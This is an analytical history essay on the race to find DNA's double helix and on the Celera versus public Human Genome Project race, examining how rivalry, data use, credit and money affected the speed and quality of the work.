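Watson sketched the pattern on the edge of his newspaper and took it home. More exact figures came from a report that Randall's group had written for a committee of its funder, the Medical Research Council. Max Perutz, who worked at the Cavendish and sat on the committee, gave the report to Watson and Crick, and they checked their model's backbone against Franklin's measurements. The report also described the symmetry of DNA crystals, from which Crick inferred that the two chains run in opposite directions. Watson writes that the report was not confidential, but that nobody at King's realized he and Crick had the data.

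Many people have therefore accused Watson and Crick of taking Franklin's work. In 2023 the zoologist Matthew Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort challenged part of this story. The University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) explains that they had found a letter to Crick from one of Franklin's colleagues and an unpublished *Time* magazine article that the journalist Joan Bruce drafted in 1953 in consultation with Franklin. Cobb and Comfort call Franklin "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix" and reject the familiar scene in which Watson sees at a glance what she had missed for months. ScienceAlert's *Franklin's Contribution to DNA Helix Discovery Was More Profound Than We Thought* quotes Bruce's draft, which describes two teams that confirmed each other's work from time to time. Science News' *What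 was Rosalind Franklin’s true role* (2023) goes further, reporting that Franklin knowingly collaborated with Watson and Crick.

This evidence makes it hard to see Franklin as a naive victim who did not understand her own data, but it is weaker evidence that she consented to Cambridge's use of the data. She could have known that the two laboratories exchanged ideas without agreeing to let Cambridge use particular unpublished figures. Wilkins told Crick he did not mind if Cambridge built models again, but Watson admits they would have gone ahead even if he had minded.

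### Which shortcuts saved time

Publishing without adequate checks led to error and gained nothing. Pauling spent five weeks on a paper that he publicly called probably wrong in April 1953. Watson and Crick's 1951 model was just as careless, but they showed it to Franklin before publishing, and she saw that it was wrong. They lost Bragg's permission to work on DNA but avoided a public mistake.

The double helix also went into print quickly and without a referee, but it had passed better checks than Pauling's model. Donohue had corrected the chemistry, and the King's scientists had the measurements to test the result. Haste was less risky than usual with DNA because an expert with the right data could find a serious fault in a model within days.

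Using rivals' data without their knowledge, on the other hand, sped the discovery and caused no error. Watson and Crick could guess that DNA was a helix, but they needed measurements to choose among the many possible helices. IFLScience's *The True Story of Rosalind Franklin Is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes the historian Howard Markel as saying that they "absolutely would not" have found the structure without Franklin's data. The time gained was limited, however, because Franklin was due to write up her results for publication within months. Early access therefore had more effect on who came first than on when the structure became known.

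Withholding credit did not speed the work or make the structure less accurate. In their paper, Watson and Crick acknowledged a general knowledge of unpublished results from King's, but wrote that they had not known the details of the two King's papers in the same issue. That is hard to reconcile with Watson's later account of the Medical Research Council report. The Exploratorium's *Some of these are given in the following communications* recounts that the researchers, their laboratory heads and the editors had agreed to publish all three papers together. Readers could easily take Franklin's paper as independent support for a model that rested partly on her measurements. She died in 1958, and four years later Crick, Watson and Wilkins received the Nobel Prize. A fuller acknowledgement would have taken Watson and Crick a few minutes to write, but it might have left them with less of the credit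 they had raced for.

### How much time the race saved

The other contenders were close behind. Klug, who wrote *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix*, found among Franklin's papers a draft she had dated 17 March 1953. It described the B form as a helix of two chains, but without the pairing of the bases. Watson and Crick reportedly believed that she would have finished within a few weeks. Wilkins meant to start building models as soon as she left King's that spring. The last step was also easy for anyone who had the idea of pairing. Hager writes that Alex Rich, who worked in Pauling's laboratory, got up in the night and built a rough double helix after hearing only that the bases paired across the centre.

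There are also reasons to think it would have taken longer. Franklin was moving to another laboratory and, according to Wilkins, would not take the DNA problem with her. In a letter quoted by Science 2.0, Wilkins complained that she had held the necessary data for nine months and would not fit a helix to it, though he was hardly a neutral judge. Pauling wrote in March that it would probably be two or three years before anyone could be reasonably sure of the structure he had proposed. A fair guess is that Watson and Crick's hurry brought the discovery of the double helix forward by a few weeks to a year, most likely by a few months.

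Cooperation might have saved more time. By late 1951 King's had the best measurements, and Crick understood the theory of how helices scatter X-rays as well as anyone. But after the first model, Watson and Crick had to assume that King's would no longer share new results, and they made little progress for a year. In his interview, Watson speculated that if he had gone to King's, he would have brought Wilkins and Franklin together. But he was speaking with half a century of hindsight, and the hostility inside King's may have done more harm than the rivalry with Cambridge.

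### A cheap project and a smaller stipend

Money had little influence on the pace of the Cambridge work, which needed wire, tin plates, cardboard and time in an existing workshop. By contrast, Watson mentions an American crystallographer who had raised a million dollars to solve the structure of a single enzyme. No patent was at stake, and Watson told a friend he was racing Pauling for the Nobel Prize.

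One funder penalized Watson financially for going to Cambridge. He had come to Europe on an American fellowship that tied him to a laboratory in Copenhagen, but in the autumn of 1951 he left for Cambridge, although the fellowship board advised him to go to Stockholm. In January 1952 the board revoked the award and, in the same letter, gave him a new one that ran for eight months instead of the usual twelve. Watson estimated that this cost him $1,000 and left him with $2,000.

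The archive at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which Watson later directed, lists letters that fit this account and files them under the National Research Council. One *Letter from Paul Weiss to James D. Watson* (1951) is dated 22 October. In a *Letter from James D. Watson to Paul Weiss* (1951), dated 13 November, Watson explained why he wanted to study DNA in Cambridge. Another *Letter from Paul Weiss to James D. Watson* (1952) is dated 21 January, which fits Watson's memory of hearing the verdict late that month. The catalogue gives no sums, so the figure of $1,000 rests on the memoir.

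The cut did not make Watson leave Cambridge. His hosts, Perutz and John Kendrew, had assured him that they could find a small English stipend if necessary, and Delbrück later had another fellowship, due to start in September 1952, transferred to the Cavendish. The episode is weak evidence of how much influence money could have, because the board took away only a third of a modest grant and other people were ready to help. Bragg had also stopped the work on DNA before the board's letter arrived. If Watson had lost all support, he might have had to leave Cambridge, and his partnership with Crick would probably have ended.

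Bragg's order had far more effect, although it took no money from either man. Bragg decided what people worked on in his laboratory, and Crick needed his goodwill to stay there after finishing a doctorate. But Bragg had no authority over Pauling. Bragg had been willing to leave DNA to King's, and changed his mind when it looked as if Pauling, in California, might find the structure first.

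## What did Celera and the public Human Genome Project do to each other's speed and quality?

The genome race gives firmer evidence than the race for the double helix. Watson and Crick never announced a timetable, so nobody can say precisely how much their fear of Pauling hurried them. The Human Genome Project published its target dates and changed them twice in the ten months after Celera's launch in May 1998. Both sides also published their sequences, which researchers later compared with a much better one.

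### Two ways to assemble a genome

The human genome is about three billion bases long, and the machines of the 1990s could read only about 550 in a row. Both sides therefore relied on shotgun sequencing. They broke many copies of the DNA into random, overlapping fragments, read the fragments, and had a computer join two reads wherever the end of one matched the start of another. Geneticists call an unbroken run of joined reads a contig. Because the reads start at random places, some bases appear in many reads and others in none, so a laboratory has to read much more DNA than the genome contains. Fivefold coverage means the reads add up to five times the length of the genome.

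Repeated DNA makes a genome hard to assemble. More than half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur in more than one place, some of them many thousands of times. Reads from two copies of a repeat look alike even if they come from different chromosomes, so the computer may join stretches that belong far apart or merge several copies into one. The gene-rich part of the fruit fly's genome is much easier to assemble because repeats make up only about 3% of it.

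To deal with repeats, the public project cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and worked out where it belonged on a map of the chromosomes. It then shotgunned each piece separately. A repeat on another chromosome could not cause errors in assembling a piece, because the computer used only the reads from that piece. The method also made it easy to divide the work among laboratories in six countries.

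Celera skipped the map and shotgunned the whole genome at once. To get across the repeats, its scientists read both ends of fragments of known approximate length (2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 bases). When the two ends fell in different contigs, Celera's software could calculate the order of those contigs and the rough distance between them, even if the sequence in the gap was unknown. Contigs linked in this way form a scaffold. In Genome Biology's *Celera defends human sequence* (2004), Robert Waterston, who had led a public sequencing centre in St Louis, compared the task to reassembling shredded Sunday newspapers. Celera shredded the whole paper, while the public project first cut it into sections.

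Geneticists had argued over the two methods in 1996 and 1997, before Celera existed. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002) wrote in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that nobody doubted the whole-genome shotgun could yield a lot of human sequence. The worry, they wrote, was that turning the result into a finished sequence would cost much more. All three led public laboratories, so they were defending their own choice.

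### The changing timetable

The public project began in 1990 as a fifteen-year programme. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that Celera proposed to sequence the genome in three years.

| Date of announcement | Public draft due | Public finished sequence due | Celera's sequence due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | No target | 2005 | |
| May 1998 | No change | No change | 2001 |
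| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 | No change |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest | No change |
| What happened | Announced June 2000 | Announced April 2003 | Announced June 2000 |

The announcements of 26 June 2000 made both sides look further ahead than they were. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American part of the public project, reported in *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) that the consortium had put fragments covering 97% of the genome in order but had assembled the sequence of only about 85%. Celera announced a first assembly on the same day, but the two assemblies it published in February 2001 date from November 2000 and January 2001, and they include public data from as late as September 2000. February 2001, when the public project also published its own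 paper, is therefore a fairer date for Celera's draft, though still ten months before the end of 2001.

The public project described its finished sequence in 2004. All of these figures leave out roughly a tenth of the genome, mostly dense repeats such as those at the middle of each chromosome. Another group published the first gapless human genome in 2022, using machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA. That genome came from cells without a Y chromosome. The complete Y followed in 2023, according to *Beef Cattle Genome Project*, a review of sequencing methods.

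### Rivalry or better machines?

The public project may not have been responding to Celera when it moved its final deadline from 2005 to 2003, even though it did so only four months after Celera's launch. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) describes a year and a half of planning, which must have begun about a year before anyone had heard of Celera. In *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, Goodman (1998) also reports that Richard Gibbs, who worked at one of the public centres, said the project had already been running two years ahead of schedule, and cites a 1995 publication in support.

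Francis Collins, NHGRI's director, admitted to Goodman that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect", but said the public project would keep the faster timetable even if Celera dropped out. Collins had an obvious interest in saying so, and many people in the private sector did not believe him. Still, the 1995 publication came before the rivalry. Celera probably made the public leaders more willing to commit to a date they already thought possible.

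Rivalry explains more of the hurry to produce a draft. In 1995 genome scientists rejected a plan to sequence a rough version first and finish it later, judging it premature. They revived the plan in 1998, and in March 1999 they moved the draft's target date up by another year and a half. The consortium gave several reasons for the change of mind. Its laboratories had shown that they could finish human sequence, biologists were eager for data, and some scientists feared that companies would lock the genome up in private databases. Only the last of these reasons depended on having a rival. Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*, written at the time, reports that the project's leaders attributed the faster schedule to the efficiency of their pilot projects, while some researchers attributed it to the race.

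Better technology made the speed possible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* attributes the 2003 date to it, along with experience from the pilots and help from foreign partners. Sequencing cost about 50 cents a base in October 1998. By March 1999 the average was 20 to 30 cents, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The public consortium then went from about 10% of the genome to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months, and by June 2000 it was reading 1,000 bases a second. Celera's rate was almost the same. Weitzman, in *The Celera paper*, describes a factory with 300 automatic machines and 175,000 reads a day, which comes to about 1,100 bases a second.

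The effects of the rivalry and the new technology are hard to separate because the two arrived together. Perkin-Elmer, the instrument maker that founded Celera with Venter, produced the new machines and also sold them to public laboratories. Better machines explain how fast the public project could sequence, but not why it covered the whole genome roughly before finishing most of it. With the same machines and no rival, its laboratories could have kept finishing one region at a time, as they had in the pilots, and biologists would have waited longer for a first look at most genes.

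A reasonable guess is that Celera brought a usable public draft forward by about a year. The public project moved its planned date for the draft eighteen months earlier. Part of that gain would have come from the sequencing machines anyway, but the original date of 2001 was probably already partly a response to Celera. Celera probably sped up the finished sequence by no more than a year, and may not have sped it up at all.

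### What the public project postponed

Some of the project's advisers disliked the idea of a draft. Goodman reports that they feared wasting money on a version everyone would later throw away, and that people with modest needs might accept the draft as the final product. The planners therefore treated it as a stage the sequence had to pass through anyway, and held each read to the same standard as before.

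| | Public draft, 2000–2001 | Finished sequence, 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the gene-rich part covered | About 90% | About 99% |
| Gaps | About 150,000 | 341 |
| Errors in single bases | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The draft had fewer errors than the one in 100 bases that the 1998 plan allowed. Its main weakness was the arrangement of the pieces. Kent and Haussler, in *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler*, describe a program that had to merge and order roughly 400,000 contigs. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues (2004), in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, later checked a version based on data from December 2000 against the nearly complete sequence. Only about 74% of the sequence that matched was in the right place and facing the right way. Many of these researchers had worked at Celera, but they used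 the public project's own sequence as the reference.

How much this mattered depended on what a biologist wanted to do. The same version of the draft contained at least half the sequence of 92% of known gene transcripts (the copies that cells make of their genes), so anyone searching for a particular gene would usually find a good part of it. But a biologist studying a long stretch of chromosome could easily make mistakes. The planners had written in 1998 that a draft would be less useful for such work.

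The draft does not seem to have delayed the finishing work, at least by the project's own timetable. The 1998 plan called for a third of the genome to be finished by the end of 2001. In February 2001 the finished share was already 35%, according to the Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*. Progress after the race fell short of NHGRI's June 2000 prediction that the final sequence would arrive considerably ahead of 2003. It arrived in April 2003. Perhaps the pressure had eased, but finishing also takes more human labour than drafting, and the prediction may have been too hopeful.

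### What Celera left out

In 1998 Venter forecast that tenfold coverage would give fewer than 5,000 contigs, with tiny gaps between them. Celera stopped at about half that coverage. Its paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports 27.3 million reads and 5.11-fold coverage, which took nine months to produce. At that pace, tenfold coverage would have taken almost eighteen months. Stopping early therefore saved more than eight months, which accounts for most of the time by which Celera finished before the end of 2001.

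A formula that Eric Lander and the mathematician Michael Waterman published in 1988 gives an idea of the cost. (Lander later joined in the public side's criticism of Celera, while Waterman co-authored Celera's defence.) A gap follows a read if no other read starts before it ends. With random reads at coverage c, this happens with probability e^(−c), so N reads leave about

N × e^(−c)

gaps. For Celera's 27.3 million reads at 5.11-fold coverage, the formula gives about 165,000 gaps. At tenfold coverage it gives about 2,400, which fits Venter's forecast.

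Real genomes have more gaps than the formula predicts, because repeats and stretches of DNA that bacteria fail to copy leave gaps that more reads will not fill. When Celera and its partners raised the coverage of the fruit fly from 6.5-fold to 11.2-fold, the number of gaps fell by 73.5%, far less than the formula predicts. Even so, Celera stopped sequencing the human genome while its sequence was still improving quickly, as Hill and Stein's model predicts for scientists who expect a rival. Celera may also have stopped to save money, because the public project was giving away data that could replace Celera's missing reads.

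Celera also left others to finish the human genome sequence. It had done the same with the fruit fly genome, and the geneticist Gerald Rubin's laboratory spent years closing the remaining gaps.

### The dispute over Celera's independence

Both assemblies that Celera published in 2001 included public sequence. For one, Celera's scientists assembled all of their own reads and the public data together. For the other, they first used the public project's mapped pieces to help sort everything into 3,845 regions, and then assembled each region separately. All the biological findings in the paper rest on this second version. The paper contained no assembly of Celera's data alone, although specialists were still arguing about whether the method could work on a genome as large as the human one. *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) had reported significant debate about it at a meeting in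 May 2000.

The main dispute was over how Celera had prepared the public data. It had cut the public contigs into artificial reads of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by half. Waterston and colleagues objected that such reads, unlike real ones, leave no gaps, so a computer can easily reassemble them into the public project's sequence. They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. With evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage, half of the reassembled sequence lay in contigs of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads, the figure was about 2,000 bases at the same coverage and only 11,000 at fivefold coverage, which was close to Celera's own. They concluded that Celera had provided neither an independent sequence nor a meaningful test of its method.

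Celera's scientists answered two weeks later in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002) pointed out that they had cut up about 678,000 separate contigs, most only a few thousand bases long, rather than the assembled public genome, and had relied on Celera's paired reads to put the sequence in order. They also reran the test, allowing for sequencing errors and mixing in the rest of the genome with all its repeats, and the figure for chromosome 22 dropped to 20,400 bases. When they cut up all the public data and reassembled it, they got 2.1 million contigs, about three times as many as they had started with.

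So cutting up the public contigs destroyed much of the assembly that Waterston and colleagues thought had been preserved, though some useful local information survived. Celera's reply convincingly explained where its long-range order came from, but it didn't answer the complaint that Celera had never shown what it could assemble from its own data alone. In 2003 Waterston, Lander and Sulston renewed their criticism in the same journal, and Mark Adams and other Celera scientists again defended the independence of their work.

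### What later evidence settled

In 2004, Istrail and colleagues provided the missing test by publishing an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 without the public project's sequence. They compared it with the public sequence of October 2003, which was nearly complete. Celera's contigs covered 92.7% of the public sequence, and about 97% of the matching sequence was in the right order and direction. Adding the public data to the same reads, with the same software, recovered only another 3.4% of the genome. By this measure, Celera's own reads were good enough for a draft, and the public sequence made that draft moderately more complete.

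The paper's conclusion that Celera's proprietary data was enough "alone" is slightly overstated. The assembly also used 104,000 pairs of end reads from a public collection of large DNA pieces, and relied on existing maps to place the scaffolds on chromosomes.

The date of the test matters more, because Celera's software had improved greatly by then. In 1999 the geneticist Maynard Olson had predicted that the whole-genome shotgun would leave more than 100,000 pieces. Celera's whole-genome assembly of November 2000 had 118,968 scaffolds, even though it included the public data. Thirteen months later, the assembly without public sequence had 4,940. The 2004 paper therefore shows that Celera had collected enough data, but not that it could have published a respectable genome in February 2001 without the public project's work.

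The comparison also shows that Celera's 2001 sequence was more than the public one with a few additions. Each of the early versions covered 86% to 88% of the later sequence, but together they covered 96.7%, so each contained sequence the other lacked. If Celera had only rebuilt the public draft, its version would have contained nearly everything in that draft. Celera's two versions were somewhat better ordered, with 79% to 80% of the matching sequence in the right place. The public version was better on large duplicated stretches, with 108 million bases of them compared with 27 million and 55 million in Celera's versions.

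Speaking to Genome Biology, Waterston accepted that the new sequence was "really independent" and said it would be good to have two human genomes, but noted that the new one still had many holes. Venter hoped the paper would end the "whining" about Celera's need for public data.

The public side had meanwhile adopted the disputed whole-genome shotgun method for drafts. In 2001, scientists at the Sanger Institute had found it hard to avoid concluding that the pure whole-genome shotgun had failed on the human genome. By the end of 2002, scientists there had used shotgun data to assemble a draft of the mouse genome. *The Phusion Assembler* (2002) describes this draft, which had 90% of the bases in just 479 scaffolds. *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* (2007) reports a shotgun draft of Venter's own genome, at 7.5-fold coverage. Both were still drafts, and the mouse project continued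 to use mapped pieces for its finished sequence. The critics were therefore more accurate in warning that a shotgun assembly would be a poor substitute for finishing than in doubting that the method could produce drafts.

### How much harm the haste did

The haste did little lasting damage to the human sequence. Biologists could see most of the public draft's defects because the project published its gaps and called the result a working draft. Unlike most teams that try to improve on a protein structure, the public laboratories could also build on the earlier work by going back to the same mapped pieces of DNA, reading them more thoroughly and closing the gaps. The advisers' fear of paying for a draft that would be thrown away proved mostly unfounded.

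Celera's shortcut was harder for outsiders to assess. Waterston and colleagues complained that Celera's paper mentioned only in passing that it had cut up public data, and did not discuss what this meant for the assembly. Scientists choosing a method for other large genomes had to wait for evidence from the mouse genome, because Celera did not release the human assembly that could have informed them until three years later. The episode delayed their work somewhat and caused a good deal of ill feeling, but it endangered nobody.

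The rivalry also kept the two projects from combining their data effectively. Their early versions jointly covered 96.7% of the later sequence, so a well-made merger in early 2001 could have given biologists a much more complete draft than either side published. Celera had both sets of data, but Myers and colleagues explain that its software output only the parts it could assemble with confidence. The public project could not make full use of Celera's reads because Celera did not allow others to redistribute them.

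The public project kept working toward a finished sequence after June 2000 because it had promised one and its funders still wanted it. Most of the public credit had already gone to the two drafts, and Celera had no plans to close the remaining gaps. If both competitors had been companies like Celera, biologists might have had to work with a draft for much longer.

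## Did money speed up or slow down the genome race?

Of the competitors in the three main races, only Celera had shareholders, so the genome race best shows how money affects a contest that is also about credit. Celera raised almost a billion dollars from investors in March 2000, and within weeks its shares had lost most of their value.

### What Celera hoped to gain

Perkin-Elmer (1998) announced the new company, Celera, on 9 May and planned to keep about 80% of it. The rest would go to Venter, his research institute, and Celera's managers and employees.

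Celera expected most of its income to come from subscriptions. In *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* (2000), Venter told a House subcommittee that Celera would sell access to data and search tools, much as Bloomberg and Lexis-Nexis do. By April 2000, five large drug companies had subscribed, and they owed no royalties on discoveries they made with the data. Celera also expected income from patents. It had filed 6,500 provisional applications, which lapse after a year unless a full application follows. It planned to pursue patents on only 100 to 300 medically important genes and to license them to more than one company.

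Celera's parent, later named Applera, could also gain from a fast race whoever won it, because its instrument business supplied both Celera and the public laboratories. Applera's *Form 10-Q* (2001), a report to American regulators, shows that Celera spent $70.3 million on research in the second half of 1999, including $26.0 million paid to the instrument business for equipment leases, materials and services. The instrument business earned $73.5 million in those six months, while Celera lost $43.7 million.

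The tax system also made the race cheaper for Celera's profitable parent. Celera's losses reduced the parent's tax bill, and the instrument business passed the saving on to Celera, up to a total of $75 million. In the second half of 1999 the tax benefit was $23.5 million, or 35% of Celera's loss before tax. This was an ordinary tax on profits, so it would also have taken a share of any later winnings.

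Profit probably doesn't explain everything Celera did. Venter said that no other genomics company was sequencing the whole human genome directly. Other companies wanted profits just as much and had evidently found more promising ways to make them. Celera also promised to publish the sequence in a scientific journal and let researchers use it free of charge. Venter argued that this would introduce them to Celera's software. Perhaps it would have, but it was an expensive way to advertise. In the same testimony, Venter warned that the public project might sacrifice its standards "for credit", and complained that Collins had reportedly compared Celera's future genome to *Mad* magazine. That remark was almost two years old, and Venter would have had little reason to bring it up if he didn't care about his scientific standing.

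Both motives gave Celera reason to hurry. Drug companies knew that the public project would release the same genes within about two years, and according to Venter they subscribed because they didn't want to wait. Celera was selling a head start, which lost value as the public laboratories caught up.

### How the public funders responded

The Wellcome Trust responded within a week of Celera's launch by adding £110 million over seven years, for a total of £205 million, according to the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing*. The Sanger Centre, the Trust's laboratory near Cambridge, would now sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The Trust wanted the data to be free, and was prepared to challenge the opportunistic patents it feared companies would file. National standing also played a part. The announcement called the work a flagship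 investment in British science and said the money would maintain the Sanger Centre's position as the source of a third of all the human sequence so far.

At first the extra money increased the British share of the work without bringing the deadline forward. Seven years from 1998 was 2005, the public project's original target. In July 1998 NHGRI, the American funder, renewed seven pilot projects for a year for $60.5 million, and its *Human Genome Sequencing Projects Receive Third Year of Funding* (1998) still gave 2005 as the date for the finished sequence.

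In 1998, some members of Congress wondered whether to keep funding the public genome project. The House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998) records a House subcommittee hearing on 17 June. Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, wrote that the members explored whether the project had become redundant after costing $1.9 billion. Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who led the Department of Energy's part of the project, defended federal funding, and so did Venter. Venter had reason to support it, because Celera's parent company sold machines to public laboratories and Celera could use the laboratories' data.

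If Congress had withdrawn its money, the public project would have slowed down but probably not stopped, because the Wellcome Trust had just proposed talks on sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain. It is hard to end a race with several independent funders by persuading one of them to leave.

The funders began to pay for speed in March 1999, when the public project moved up the target date for its draft to spring 2000. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) reports that the Wellcome Trust rearranged its funding to release £48 million, nearly a quarter of its £205 million commitment, over the next twelve months for staff and equipment. Michael Morgan, who ran the Trust's genome campus, said pooled expertise and more resources had made an earlier draft possible.

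On the same day, NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres. This figure is harder to interpret, because Seachrist reported that the laboratories would receive the money in varying amounts over five years. Equal instalments would have been about $16 million a year, yet in July 1998 the same three laboratories had been awarded $43 million for a single year. Either NHGRI paid most of the new money early or other grants continued alongside it. The awards concentrated the work, since only the largest pilot projects could compete for them, though others could apply later. The Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, which had received $8.2 million for the year from July 1998, was now awarded $35 million.

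More money very likely sped up the public draft, because laboratories needed it to buy faster sequencing machines. But the funders had released that money partly because Celera existed, so private investment in Celera also led to more public funding for its competitor.

The public money in turn threatened Celera's profits, because public laboratories released their data within a day and Celera could not charge much for a gene that anyone could look up. Celera nevertheless moved its completion date up from 2001 to 2000 by April 2000. The public project's acceleration reduced Celera's expected profit, but it also increased how much of that profit Celera would lose with each month of delay, which gave it a reason to hurry, as in the earlier worked example.

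### The share sale and the fall of March 2000

Celera was spending its cash quickly before the share sale. According to Applera, Celera had $54.0 million at the end of 1999, after borrowing $46.0 million in the previous six months. In those months it had spent a net $69.8 million on operations and investments. At that rate its cash would have run out in mid-May 2000, about five weeks before the two drafts were announced. The parent company was profitable and could borrow, so it would probably have covered the gap, but Celera still depended on someone being willing to keep funding it.

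The boom in technology shares removed that dependence. Celera had planned to raise about $300 million, but Seachrist reports that it sold 3.8 million shares at $225 each, for $855 million. BioCentury's *Celera sells overallotment* (2000) puts the total at $983.3 million after Celera sold more shares to meet demand. The offering closed on 6 March.

Eight days later, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair issued a joint statement calling for free access to data on the human genome. It restated the public project's existing policy and did not change patent law, but some news reports overstated it. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) reports that one news organization paraphrased the White House press secretary as saying that the patent office had decided against patents on individual genes. Investors sold, and Celera's shares fell by 19% that day according to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair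 Stoke Debate on Gene Data*, or by 25%, to $142, according to CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000). The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell by more than 12%.

Lewis writes that the market soon rallied, but Celera's shares went on to fall much further. On 5 April, Clinton said that companies should be able to patent genomic discoveries with specific commercial uses. BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000) reports that Celera's shares rose by about $41 that day to $115, so they had closed at about $74 the day before. At that price, buyers in the March offering had lost two-thirds of their money in a month. The 14 March statement cannot account for the whole loss, because technology shares in general were falling. Even on the day of the statement, the wider Nasdaq index lost 4%, and analysts pointed to profit-taking and unsustainable prices.

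None of this visibly slowed either side. On 6 April Venter told Congress that Celera expected to finish that year. A White House official testified the same month that the public draft was still due by June. Both sides announced their drafts on 26 June. Celera spent $99.5 million on research in the second half of 2000, 41% more than a year earlier, though some of that paid for newer projects such as the mouse genome.

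The events of March 2000 are weak evidence that the threat to profits made no difference, because Celera already had its money. At the end of June it held $1.11 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for almost eight years of research at its late-1999 rate of spending. A lower share price makes it harder to raise new money, but Celera didn't need any. It had also told investors that the proceeds were for work after the human genome, such as studying what genes and proteins do. By mid-March it was about two-thirds of the way through its nine months of human sequencing, so stopping would have wasted most of the project's cost and left Celera without the credit for finishing.

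The fall did reduce the reward for Celera's own people. At the end of 1999, options and warrants covered 14.0 million Celera shares, compared with about 52 million in existence. Yet at $74 the shares were still at ten times the previous year's low, and anyone with options from before the boom could still expect to do very well. So a large cut to an enormous prize did not slow people who were close to winning it. We can infer little from this about what would have happened if the prize had looked small from the beginning, or if the crash had come in February, before the sale.

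The accounts also suggest that a lack of money was not the reason Celera stopped at half its planned coverage. At the late-1999 rate of spending, another eight or nine months of research would have cost about $100 million, a tenth of what Celera had in hand. Venter told Congress that reading both ends of each fragment had made the extra sequencing unnecessary.

Other genomics companies also kept going after the crash. Wiechers, Perin and Cook-Deegan (2013), in *The emergence of commercial genomics*, gathered data on 470 such firms from 1990 to 2004. Hiring and research spending at the leading firms continued to grow despite the collapse in share prices in 2000 and 2001. But these were the companies least likely to run short of money. By 2004, 30% of the firms in the database had closed or been acquired.

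### What Celera's terms did to later research

To sell its data, Celera had to restrict what other people did with it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, revised 2013) estimates how much this held back science. From 2001 anyone could look at Celera's sequence, and academics could use it in non-commercial research if they agreed not to pass it on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera's restrictions on a gene no longer had any effect once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced them all.

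Williams compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6% of those known, with 2,851 genes that first appeared in the public data that year.

| | Celera's genes | Public genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the harm, because public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. Williams adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000, and the gaps narrowed but did not disappear. Williams puts the remaining reduction in later research and product development at 20% to 30%, although for papers alone the adjusted gap is only 12% to 15% of the average.

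Williams ran two further tests that did not compare Celera's genes with anyone else's. The first followed the same genes over time. Each gained about 0.11 more papers a year once it was in the public domain, nearly half the yearly average for all genes. The second compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, because earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups were soon getting similar numbers of papers each year, but scientists still knew less about the genes that Celera had held for longer. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year, though the gap in knowledge was clearly significant in only two of the later years.

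The terms deterred academics even though they could use the data for free. Williams suggests that many were unsure what the agreement allowed. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped to commercialize their findings, and would have had to negotiate with a company that might develop the same idea itself.

Williams notes that these estimates compare Celera's terms with immediate free release, not with a world without Celera. If Celera had never existed, nobody could have used those 1,682 genes until the public project reached them, and the public draft would probably have come later as well. The estimates therefore don't show that Celera's entry was bad for science on balance, though they do suggest that a government or charity could have done some good by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. Scientists may also have switched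 to other genes instead of doing less research, in which case the total loss would be smaller.

Patents, which had caused most of the alarm in 1998 and 2000, seem to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for patents on human genes. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. After accounting for this in two ways, they found that gene patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on later research and investment. Patents may have done less harm than Celera's contracts because a patent makes an invention public, while the contracts restricted how scientists could share the data.

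### From data to drugs

Once the race was over, Celera had to find a business that would last. Its revenue grew from $16.6 million in the second half of 1999 to $38.6 million in the second half of 2000, but its operating loss also grew, from $71.6 million to $110.4 million. By then it earned almost as much in interest on its cash, $35.3 million, as it did from customers. Applera warned investors that the release of public data might force Celera to lower its fees.

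The company moved towards developing drugs and diagnostic tests. It announced in June 2001 that it was buying Axys Pharmaceuticals and completed the purchase that November, according to BioWorld. Venter left in January 2002. Coghill wrote in BioWorld that Applera planned to spend $75 million in a year on turning the human genome into commercial products.

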